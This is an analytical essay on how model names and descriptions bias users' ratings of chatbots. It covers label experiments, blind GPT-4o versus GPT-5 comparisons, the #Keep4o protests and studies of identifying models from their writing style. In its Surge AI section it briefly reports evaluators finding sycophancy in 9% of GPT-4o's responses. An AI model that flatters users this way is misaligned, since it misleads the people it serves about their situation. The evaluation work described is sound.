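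Besides the name, the page gave the model's release year, its knowledge cutoff, scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with the rest of the family. A participant who had never heard of GPT-5 could see from the scores that it was supposed to be good. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole description, and the name alone would probably have moved judgments less.

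Participants rated the model before using it:

| Rating before use | Oversold | Correct description | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.67 points on perceived intelligence. Dividing this gap by the typical spread of ratings within a group gives Cohen's *d*, which can be compared across scales. Here *d* was 0.66. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen undersold one about 68% of the time. For usefulness and ease of use, *d* was 0.43, which gives about 62%.

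Nobody in the experiment compared two models, so these percentages don't show how often people prefer one model to another. People who see two names side by side may react more strongly to the difference, or may pay more attention to the answers.

Morabito and colleagues did not correct for the number of significance tests they ran, which makes false positives more likely. After a strict correction for the six comparisons they made between the groups' first ratings, the gap in perceived intelligence (*p* = 0.0009) would still be significant, but the gap in usefulness and ease of use (*p* = 0.029) would not.

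### Does an old name hurt more than a new name helps?

Underselling a model seems to lower ratings of its perceived intelligence more than overselling raises them. Participants whose model was undersold rated it 0.54 points lower than people who had read a correct description, while those whose model was oversold rated it only 0.13 points higher. A developer might conclude that a dated name would hurt a model's ratings more than a new name would help them.

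The design of the experiment rules out this conclusion. Before anyone had used a model, only the page could affect their rating, and the three groups read different mixtures of the same pages. Let *b*, *m* and *t* be the average ratings that people give after reading about the bottom, middle and top model in a family. Two thirds of the oversold group read about the top model and one third about the middle one. The undersold group read about the bottom model and the middle one in the same proportions, and the correctly informed group was split evenly among the three. The expected averages are therefore

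- oversold: (*m* + 2*t*) / 3
- correct description: (*b* + *m* + *t*) / 3
- undersold: (2*b* + *m*) / 3

The middle expression is halfway between the other two for any *b*, *m* and *t*, so the correctly informed group should have averaged about 5.13. It averaged 5.33. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the apparent asymmetry is probably chance too.

The same expressions show that the pages had an effect larger than the gap between the groups. The oversold average minus the undersold average is two thirds of (*t* − *b*). That gap was 0.67 points, so reading about the newest model instead of the oldest raised perceived intelligence by about one point on the seven-point scale.

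This estimate assumes that people gave their first ratings after reading the page. Morabito and colleagues treat the ratings that way in their results, but they describe the procedure as giving the first survey before the page. If the survey did come first, the page could not have caused the gap. Random assignment would seldom produce such a large gap by chance, so the order in the results is more likely to be right.

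### What remains after people use the model

A first impression matters less to a developer if it disappears once people start using the model. Morabito and colleagues had each participant complete three tasks with the model, spending at least five minutes on each. Participants tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases (one turned CRTW into "Cats Request Tuna Weekends"). They then rated the model again.

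The oversold group's ratings fell and the undersold group's rose. People who had read a correct description also became slightly less impressed. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed but did not fully close, according to Morabito and colleagues, who show this in charts but give no figure for the remaining gap.

Part of the narrowing arose because the two groups used different models. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while in the undersold group it was the other way round. The oversold participants therefore had more reason to be disappointed.

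Morabito and colleagues allowed for this by taking into account which level of model each person had used. The more the page had exaggerated, the more people lowered their ratings. This does not show that exaggeration backfires, because people who had read a flattering page started with higher ratings and so had further to fall. The same pattern would appear if everyone had forgotten the page and ended up with the same opinion. Exaggeration backfires only if people who were oversold a model end up rating it lower than people who used the same model after reading an honest description.

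Klesel and Messer also found a difference after use, in their experiment with a five-star and a three-star chatbot that were secretly the same model. People who had picked the three-star version were less satisfied and rated its quality lower (a median of 5.00 against 5.33). Based on their figures, a random five-star user would be more satisfied than a random three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

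This looks like the 68% gap that Morabito and colleagues found before use, but it is weaker evidence because participants chose their own version. The 68 people who gave up two stars for a better energy rating may have been more critical of AI to begin with than the 105 who did not.

Both experiments lasted a single session, so they show that a label can affect ratings after several exchanges, but not whether it still does after a month. Ma and colleagues cite studies of products such as activity trackers and virtual reality systems, in which people's interest often rose at first and then declined as the novelty wore off. If chatbots follow this pattern, a successor would benefit most from being new during its launch week, which is also when a developer is most likely to be collecting ratings.

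### Do the ratings measure the model at all?

Morabito and colleagues conclude from their experiment that users' ratings of a model reflect how their expectations were managed at least as much as the model itself. The quality of the work that participants produced with the model barely predicted the change in their ratings. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, it was −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for perceived intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor, at 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

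The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the measure of quality was unreliable. The researchers had GPT-5 mark each piece of work, and its marks correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30). The human raters agreed with one another no better, which is understandable when judging how funny a phrase is. An unreliable measure of quality will appear only weakly related to anything else, including people's opinion of the model. A participant who thought a phrase was hilarious might reasonably have raised the model's rating even if GPT-5 gave the phrase a low mark.

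It is also unsurprising that people who had just said a model exceeded their expectations rated it more highly. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions used different scales and were asked at different times, so the connection is not automatic. That is true, but both answers could still reflect the same opinion.

Participants got clearly better results when they used a more capable model, with a standardised coefficient of 0.44. The coefficient for being told that they had a more capable model was 0.14, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28), though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

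### How a name changes the conversation

The label can affect how people ask for an answer as well as how they judge it. In the phrase-writing task, oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. They mostly gave orders, such as telling the model to try again. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on what the model had written.

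The finished phrases also differed. Morabito and colleagues scored how similar each one was to the closest message from the model, with 1 meaning identical text. The oversold group averaged 0.32 and the undersold group 0.17, so people who thought they had a better model kept more of its wording.

These differences were small or inconsistent in the other two tasks. They might have been larger for the phrases because the phrases left more to the participant's imagination. But the phrases also came last for everyone, so the differences may have grown as the session went on.

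Two kinds of labelled comparison can therefore give different results. If raters read answers that the developer collected beforehand, the names can affect only their judgment. If raters write their own prompts, the names can also change the prompts and therefore the answers. A user who believes that the successor is brilliant may give it a vague instruction and get a vague reply, then explain the same task properly to the incumbent. The incumbent might then win because it received a better prompt. A label effect measured on fixed answers would not include the effect of these different prompts.

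Live testing is closer to normal use, so a developer may want to include this effect. But the developer should not attribute the whole difference between the two results to prejudice in how people read the answers.

### When a label lowers the rating

A label does not always help the newer technology. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that people trusted the same information more when the label attributed it to a human than to an AI system. They also tracked participants' eye movements and concluded that people relied heavily on the label as a shortcut.

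This result suggests that the direction of a label effect depends on what people believe about the source. It doesn't predict which of two AI models will win a comparison, because raters know that both answers come from AI. *From Expectation to Evaluation*, by Sun, Dillion and colleagues, covers source labels along with other cues, such as signs of expertise and identity. Morabito and colleagues cite it as evidence that cues can push evaluations up or down regardless of quality.

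The word "new" probably helped in the experiment with mice and keyboards because people expect new versions of a product to be better. Version numbers can give the same impression. Morabito and colleagues chose the GPT and Claude families partly because ordinary people recognise which version comes later. Even without seeing the scores, a participant could guess that GPT-5 was supposed to improve on GPT-4. A developer that gives a new model a higher number may therefore get some of the benefit of a "new" label without using the word.

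A higher version number can count against a model if people have read that the latest version makes more mistakes, because they can use the number to identify which model to avoid. Names without an obvious order might have little effect in either direction. None of these experiments tested a successor with a bad reputation, so they can't show how much its name would lower its share.

### Why the physician study can't supply the missing figure

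*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) appears to compare how professionals rate the same models with and without their names. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated answers from GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system designed for medicine. They knew which system had written each answer in the first stage but not in the second.

The physicians gave 75 answers in each stage a median score of 4.0 out of 5, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the stages (*p* = 0.90). This does not establish that the names had no effect.

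But hiding the names was only one of several changes between the stages:

- **The questions:** The physicians brought 25 problems from their own patients to the first stage and 25 different ones to the second.
- **The person using the AI:** In the first stage, the physicians questioned the systems themselves and could ask up to ten questions about each problem. In the second, trained researchers with experience of these systems obtained the answers for them.
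- **The presentation:** The physicians first saw each system's output as it was. In the second stage, the researchers gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style.
- **The competition:** The second stage added an answer written by a human researcher to each set of three AI answers. The physicians knew that one of the four was human, but not which one.

Any of these changes could have hidden a label effect. For example, if seeing the names raised ratings by 0.3 points in the first stage, and the researchers' more skilful prompts raised them by 0.3 points in the second, the averages would be equal even though the names had an effect.

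The answers the physicians rated were not equivalent in the two stages. Ben Shitrit and colleagues judged 99% of the citations in the first stage to be relevant to the case, compared with 86% in the second.

The study is also small. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that, if ratings had a standard deviation of one point, they could reliably detect a difference of about half a point on the five-point scale. But all the ratings came from five people, who may each have had their own rating habits, so the study may only have been able to detect larger differences than that. The main comparison also pooled the three systems, so if OpenEvidence's name raised its ratings and GPT-4o's name lowered its ratings, the two effects could have cancelled out.

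Despite these problems, the study is still of use for its own purpose, which was to test whether physicians were more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves than with answers someone else had prepared. The change of user was a deliberate part of that test.

### People with no history with either product

In the clearest of these experiments, the "new" label helped the newer version. Ma and colleagues' participants had not encountered either product before that day, so choosing the "new" one did not mean changing habits, rewriting saved prompts or giving up a product they would miss.

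Someone who has worked with the existing model for a year knows what they would lose by switching, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that this loss can outweigh the appeal of something new. In that case, the label effect could shrink or reverse.

Morabito and colleagues come slightly closer to this situation, since some of their participants had presumably used ChatGPT or Claude before. The page affected frequent chatbot users about as much as people who seldom used chatbots, which suggests that general experience does not protect against a sales pitch. But the researchers did not ask about participants' history with the particular models on the page, and they note that the effect of reputations formed that way remains untested. A frequent user of one company's chatbot may have no opinion of another's. The experiment also did not take a familiar model away from anyone.

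The results are most directly useful to a developer trying to win new customers. If 60% of people who know neither model prefer the successor in a labelled comparison, all ten points above an even split could come from the label, because identical products produced a lead of up to 27 points. The developer can't assume the label will help the successor among existing users, so it needs to test people who already rely on the incumbent and report their results separately.

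## GPT-4o against GPT-5: what the blind tests showed

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. It removed GPT-4o, the previous default for most users, from the menu along with several other models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no notice period. Anyone who reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o got answers from GPT-5.

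Many users protested. The next day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could select it again, but free users could not.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the days around GPT-5's launch. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some users also complained that GPT-5's writing was less creative. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters cared about but not how many users agreed with them.

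The posts suggest that some of these people missed GPT-4o's answers and others missed its name. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". This person might have rejected another model even if it had written the same words. Another user complained that GPT-5 deflected blame and ignored users' emotions. A blind comparison can test complaints like this one, which are about the answers.

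### Surge AI's test

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, paid 490 evaluators to compare the two models in 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on topics that bring out a model's personality, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. They did not test science or advanced reasoning.

In each conversation, the models appeared as "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The evaluators judged each model on 13 points, including tone, length and truthfulness, and gave their reasons. They then chose the better response overall. They spent 750 hours on this, or about 53 minutes per conversation, so they probably read much more carefully than someone voting quickly on a website.

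GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons, GPT-5 won 43%, and 9% were ties. GPT-4o's preference share was therefore 52.5%, a lead of about 17 points on the Elo scale.

A lead this small could easily be chance. Let *p* and *q* be the two models' shares of the judgments, and let *n* be the number of judgments. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of the gap between the models is

√[ (*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n* ] = √[ (0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²) / 850 ] ≈ 0.033

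Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.4 percentage points. The five-point gap is smaller than that, so the result is compatible with anything from a 1.4-point lead for GPT-5 to an 11.4-point lead for GPT-4o. If people had no preference between the models, about one test in eight would still show a gap of at least five points in either direction.

The real margin of error is probably wider, because some evaluators judged more than one conversation and may have favoured the same model each time. In the extreme case where no evaluator's preference ever changed, the test would contain only 490 independent opinions, and the margin of error would be at least 8.4 points.

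Surge AI says in one place that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o and in another that they showed a "clear preference" for it. "Slightly preferred" is a fair description of these 850 conversations, but the data can't establish a clear preference. Reducing the margin of error to five points would have taken about 1,400 independent conversations. The test doesn't show that the models were equally popular either, since a ten-point lead for GPT-4o would also fit the data.

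The company itself paid for the study. It benefits commercially if human evaluators notice things that automated tests miss, but it has no obvious stake in which of OpenAI's models wins.

The overall result was nearly even, despite large differences between the answers and some evaluators' strong feelings about each model. Evaluators found problems with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They thought GPT-4o sounded less robotic, but flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had sensed their emotional state as a friend would. Another, who wanted practical advice about dating, found that it offered only reassurance.

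### The public voting site

An anonymous developer known as @flowersslop built a website where anyone could take a blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that users could choose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, with topics ranging from creative writing to technical problems. In each round, they picked one of two answers to the same prompt. At the end, the site showed which model they had chosen more often.

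The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise users could easily tell which was which. But this also removed some of what people said they missed, so a user who liked GPT-4o's long replies could not vote for them.

A slight majority of people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5. VentureBeat gave no totals, and people who post their results may not be typical of those who take the test. Suppose 1,000 people take it and half prefer each model. If 10% of those who preferred GPT-5 post their results, but only 8% of the others do, the public will see 50 results for GPT-5 and 40 for GPT-4o, an apparent win for GPT-5 of 56% to 44%. The bias could also run the other way, since angry fans of GPT-4o had a reason to publicise results in its favour.

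Individual results were also unreliable. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi reported picking GPT-5 in 11 rounds and GPT-4o in 9, and said the answers were often essentially the same. Someone who chose at random in all 20 rounds would get a split at least that uneven about 82% of the time. The five-round version was even less reliable, since a user who preferred GPT-5's answers 55% of the time in the long run would still have about a 41% chance of seeing GPT-4o declared the winner.

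### A test with people who give advice

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues included GPT-4o because so many users had asked for it back. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and human resources staff. Each person read two of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and judged four unlabelled replies to each. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each wrote one of the replies, and Reddit users wrote the other two.

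Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. That is true of the average ratings, where GPT-4o was slightly ahead, but not of the rankings. When people ranked the replies by overall effectiveness, the two models did about equally well. When they considered the benefit over several months, GPT-4o did better, but not significantly. The difference was 1.78 times its standard error, below the roughly 1.96 needed for significance.

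The three tests differed in several ways:

| | Surge AI | Public voting site | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | Personal advice, venting, casual chat | Creative writing to technical problems | Self-discipline |
| **Instructions to the models** | None mentioned | Short answers, no formatting | The same instructions for both models |
| **Judges** | 490 paid evaluators | Members of the public | 161 people with advice-giving jobs |
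| **Result** | 48% for GPT-4o, 43% for GPT-5, 9% ties | Slight majority of posted results for GPT-5 | No significant difference in the rankings |

The tests in the first two columns differed in topics and judges as well as style, so they don't establish that GPT-4o won on style or that GPT-5 moved ahead because both models had to write plainly. According to VentureBeat, many technical users said they preferred GPT-5, while those who wanted emotional support or help with creative work often still favoured GPT-4o. Surge's evaluators did not test technical topics, which could have helped GPT-4o regardless of style. There may also be no difference to explain, because neither test clearly established a winner.

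OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer within about two weeks of its launch, so later tests may have used a different version from the one people first complained about.

### GPT-5 on SEAL Showdown

The three tests asked people to judge answers outside their normal use of a chatbot. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown instead collects votes while people use the company's chat application. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first there among 13 models. Surge's test and the public voting site also used GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 that answers without a long reasoning stage.

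GPT-4o was not in the ranking, so Showdown did not compare it with GPT-5. The closest substitute is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on the same day. GPT-4.1 shared third place, 44 points behind GPT-5 Chat. That lead implies users would prefer GPT-5 Chat over GPT-4.1 about 56% of the time, after adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

Showdown's contests are blind and always include the user's current model. This was often GPT-4.1, the most used model in the application. Scale AI included a term in its calculations for any advantage or disadvantage of being the current model. It did not report the size of this effect, which would help show whether people favour the model they are using even when its name is hidden.

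A later Scale AI post, *SEAL Showdown*, added the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. At its default setting, this version ranked 19th of 22 models, while GPT-5 Chat shared first place. The reasoning version ranked lower the more it reasoned, placing 14th on the low setting and 21st on the high one.

The company wondered whether these results had something to do with collecting votes in the middle of ordinary conversations. It therefore hired annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 still lost to 11 of its 12 opponents. Against GPT-4.1, it won only 31% of the contests that had a winner. With about 80 contests, the margin of error is roughly ten points in either direction, so this was a clear defeat. (The company gives the total number of contests as 846, but the figures for the individual opponents add up to 918. It does not explain the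 difference.)

The annotators' preference for GPT-4.1 makes it less likely that loyalty to the current model explains GPT-5's low ranking. In the application, GPT-5 might have lost votes because users were used to the other model or because its reply didn't fit the earlier conversation. The annotators had no earlier conversation to continue. But Scale AI does not say whether it hid the models' names from them. If they could see the names, their opinions of GPT-5 may have affected the result.

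The annotators also knew they were testing the models, did it as a job, and wrote different prompts from ordinary users. Even a sharp difference between the two groups' votes would therefore have been hard to explain.

### Why none of these results gives a label effect

None of the three tests of GPT-4o against GPT-5 had a matching labelled comparison. Neither did the votes in Scale AI's application.

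The online protests cannot fill this gap. The protesters chose to take part and were reacting to a whole product, often after months of use, while Surge's evaluators were paid to judge particular answers. If the protesters were much more hostile to GPT-5 than the evaluators were, knowing the models' names might be the reason, but so might any of these other differences.

GPT-4o's 52.5% share in Surge's blind test doesn't show whether seeing the models' names would have raised or lowered that share. Surge could have shown the same conversations to a similar group with the names visible. If 60% of that group had preferred GPT-4o, the names would have raised its share by 7.5 points, perhaps because people were attached to GPT-4o. If only 45% had preferred it, the names would have lowered its share by 7.5 points, perhaps because people expected a model called GPT-5 to be better.

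These tests also did not report separate results for people who regularly used GPT-4o, which is a serious problem because those were the people who lost something. Imagine that one evaluator in ten was a regular GPT-4o user and preferred its answers 75% of the time, while everyone else was evenly divided. GPT-4o's overall share would be

(0.10 × 75%) + (0.90 × 50%) = 52.5%

This is exactly the share in Surge's test. The same total would appear if every evaluator slightly preferred GPT-4o, regardless of which model they normally used. In the first case, OpenAI would be taking away a model that some customers strongly preferred even when they couldn't see its name, while in the second, hardly anyone would have much to complain about.

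Kumar and colleagues asked people how often they used AI models, and found that this made little difference to how people rated the models. But the question was about AI models in general, so someone who used Claude every day would count as experienced without ever having used GPT-4o.

Group averages can hide large differences between individuals. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of texts by GPT-4o and GPT-5. As a group, they preferred GPT-5 for empathy 68.6% of the time. But one person preferred GPT-4o on four of the six qualities they judged, while another preferred GPT-5 on all six.

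### Other reasons people may have objected

Even a perfect measurement of the label effect would not fully explain the protests, because OpenAI changed much more than the model's name and answers.

**People lost the ability to choose.** A user might have accepted GPT-5 as an option but resented being forced to use it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) sorted posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum by topic. During the backlash, 12.2% of posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, and 11.3% complained about GPT-4o's removal or a loss of control. A post could fall into both groups.

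*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis of the protest, had a similar result. About 15% of the classifiable posts were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. In her data, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. But this difference came from only 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also talked about rights. The link is not very surprising, since saying that a company forced a model on you is already close to complaining about your rights. It also can't show that people would have stayed quiet if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in the model menu.

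**"GPT-5" in ChatGPT was several models.** ChatGPT now used an automatic router to choose which version answered each request. thezvi reported that the router was broken at first and often chose badly even after that. He also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who had early access to GPT-5, as saying that it treated a problem as easy about two thirds of the time. A user could get both a good answer and a poor one from "GPT-5" in the same conversation.

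Surge's test and the public voting site avoided this problem by using GPT-5 Chat directly. This made the comparison cleaner, but it meant they did not test what people were complaining about. The large gap on Showdown between GPT-5 Chat and the reasoning version shows how much the version can matter to users. If the router caused many of the bad experiences, people could prefer GPT-5 Chat in a blind test and still have good reason to dislike GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

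**People lost habits and conversations.** According to Lai, users had learned GPT-4o's quirks and developed prompts that worked well with it. When GPT-5 took over their existing conversations, it had to continue in a style it had not set. Another 7.6% of the posts in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* were about lost, deleted or missing conversations. A blind test that starts with a new prompt cannot detect any of these problems, but testing the models on users' old prompts and conversations would detect some.

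Altman had raised expectations by promising that GPT-5 would be OpenAI's smartest and most useful model yet. thezvi listed the name and the hype among the reasons people were disappointed, along with strict temporary usage limits that people thought were permanent. The limits had nothing to do with the quality of the answers, but the name and the hype might have led people to judge the answers more harshly.

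These explanations are compatible with a real preference for GPT-4o's answers. Someone could dislike GPT-5's tone, get worse results from their old prompts and resent the lack of choice, all at once. The blind tests suggest only that, among participants, the preference for one model's answers over the other's was fairly small on average.

### GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o remained available to paying users for about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since tried to provide these qualities in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

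The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because most users could not choose it. thezvi wrote in August 2025 that 98% of people used ChatGPT for free. If that was still true in January, 0.1% of all users would be 5% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people.

Even the 5% figure may not reflect how many paying users preferred GPT-4o's answers, because they had to select the model themselves. Willison noted that before GPT-5, many people had stuck with GPT-4o because it was the default, even when better models were available. After the launch, its successors benefited from being the default instead. The figure also counts only daily use, so it leaves out people who returned to GPT-4o once a week for creative writing. OpenAI could reasonably use the figure to decide whether to keep the model, but it did not come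 from comparing the models.

Users protested again in February, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. This time they had 15 days' notice and had been able to use both generations of models for months, so the lack of warning in August cannot fully explain their attachment to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company retired GPT-4o anyway. OpenAI retired GPT-5 on the same schedule and GPT-5.1 less than a month later, on March 11.

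The people who were still choosing GPT-4o in January would have been ideal participants for a blind test, because they knew the model well and had kept using it after trying the alternatives. If they had still preferred its answers to GPT-5.2's with the names hidden, OpenAI would have had good evidence that its attempt to reproduce GPT-4o's warmth had not worked for them. If the preference had disappeared, the name or their habits would have become a more likely explanation for their choice. Such a test was still possible after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because the company continued to offer the model to software developers.

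## Can people recognise their usual model when its name is hidden?

The subscribers who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 knew the model so well that a blind test might have been impossible with them. Someone who has read a model's answers every day for a year may recognise its style within a few lines, even when its name is hidden.

Another objection to blind comparisons, separate from the case for labels, is that hiding the name is least likely to work on long-standing users, who have habits to lose and loyalty that could bias them. It works on people who are new to both models, but they have no such habits or loyalty. Once long-standing users recognise the incumbent, they remember how far they trust it and how much they would mind losing it, just as they would if they saw its name. The developer then has a labelled comparison for its regular users and a blind one for everyone else, and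 it cannot tell the votes apart because filters like Arena's can check only the text of the conversation.

Raters may not need to be familiar with both models. If they know that the test compares their usual model with its replacement, recognising either answer also identifies the other.

The objection holds only if models' answers differ consistently, people notice the differences, and recognising a model changes how they vote. The evidence that the answers differ is strong, but there is much less on what people notice and hardly any on whether recognition changes their votes.

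### What software can tell from the text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each model. It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When choosing between only two of these models, it was right at least 97% of the time.

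The researchers also removed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained new classifiers on what was left:

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another AI model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another AI model | 91.8% |
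| A one-paragraph summary by another AI model | 58.1% |

Formatting helps a lot in identifying a model, but many other clues remain without it. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for plain text without lists or bold type, and software's accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. The public GPT-4o and GPT-5 voting site relied on a similar instruction, which would not have stopped software from telling apart models made by different companies.

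Models from one company are harder to distinguish. With four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to distinguish only two sizes, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, depending on the pair. These models were all from the same generation, though, and an old model and its successor may differ more.

Models also become harder to tell apart when they are trained on similar data. Sun and colleagues trained two models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Training a new model on the old model's answers may therefore make the two harder to tell apart, although the researchers did not test this.

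### Recognising the lab or the version

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models, rather than a trained classifier, to name the model that had written a text. They showed one text at a time and gave no list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

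Recognising a lab's style would help someone tell ChatGPT from a competitor. It wouldn't help much in telling an old model from its replacement, because the same lab usually made both. A rater who thinks "this sounds like OpenAI" still doesn't know which answer came from GPT-4o and which from GPT-5.

The AI models were much worse at naming exact versions than labs. Across texts from all 11 labs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab 44.8% of the time, the right family of models (such as Claude Opus) 27.9%, and the exact model 7.1%. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for 5.8% of the texts. Its 98% score for naming labs came from texts by only three companies, so the drop to 5.8% is partly due to the harder set of texts.

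These low figures don't show that different versions write alike. When Argon and Opus 5.5 named the right lab but the wrong version, they usually picked an older model. Opus 5.5 identified about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025 but none of those by the 24 released in 2026, probably because it had learned too little about the new models to name them. A person in a blind test has an easier task, because they only need to recognise the model they already know.

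In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested software on a task closer to the rater's. They trained each detector to recognise one model, then gave it pairs of answers to prompts from Arena, with one answer in each pair from that model. The GPT-4o detector picked out GPT-4o's answer 90.8% of the time on average against 11 other models. The figure was 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

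In one of these comparisons, the detector distinguished Claude Sonnet 4 from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91.5% of the time, so two generations of the same line can differ consistently. But the difference was not obvious, since a simpler program that counted words and two-word phrases was right only 63.5% of the time on the same pair, and one that considered only the number of words did slightly worse than chance. The main detector was also less accurate at distinguishing GPT-4o from the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 74%.

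### Why a classifier's score says little about people

Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 labelled answers from each model in the test. A person who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day reads about 7,300 answers in a year, which is not far short of that number, but they may all come from the person's usual model. Nobody has pointed out which of that model's habits are unusual, and the person was reading to get something done, not to learn its style.

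People can easily notice some of the clues. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to use "based on" and "according to". Most readers would probably miss other clues, such as Claude's less frequent use of "the" and "and".

People also have information that the software lacked. A user may remember that their usual model always turns a request for a short email into three paragraphs, or that it makes the same mistake whenever they ask about their knitting pattern. They could therefore recognise the model from its answers to their own prompts, even if they would miss it in answers to a stranger's.

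### What people notice

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice when one facial recognition model replaces another without an announcement. In eight rounds, 252 participants looked through historical photos for the person in an American Civil War portrait. Each round used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its 2021 successor, chosen at random. After every round but the first, participants said whether the model had changed.

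Participants in a study by Mohanty and colleagues correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They said it had changed 57.0% of the time when it had, and 61.6% of the time when it had not. These figures show only that people tended to answer "changed" in either case, although Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed.

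The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and participants could see the number for both rounds when they answered. Perhaps they attributed the difference to the photo, which usually also changed between rounds. They still rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. Evidently, people can notice better results without realising that a different model produced them, and blind comparisons rely on this.

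The study is weak evidence about long-time chatbot users because its participants had no previous experience with either model and saw lists of faces rather than prose. They also compared each round with their memory of the one before, whereas raters in a blind comparison see both answers at once.

Complaints from ChatGPT users in September 2025, however, suggest that some people can notice when another model replaces their usual one. Users who had selected GPT-4o said that a different model was answering some of their messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides". On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (statement reproduced in Willison,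 2025).

Some of these users may have recognised the change in style, but they had other clues. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published report, states that technical data from the service confirmed the switching, and dates the discovery to September 27, the day before Turley's statement. ChatGPT also named the active model if asked, and The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked.

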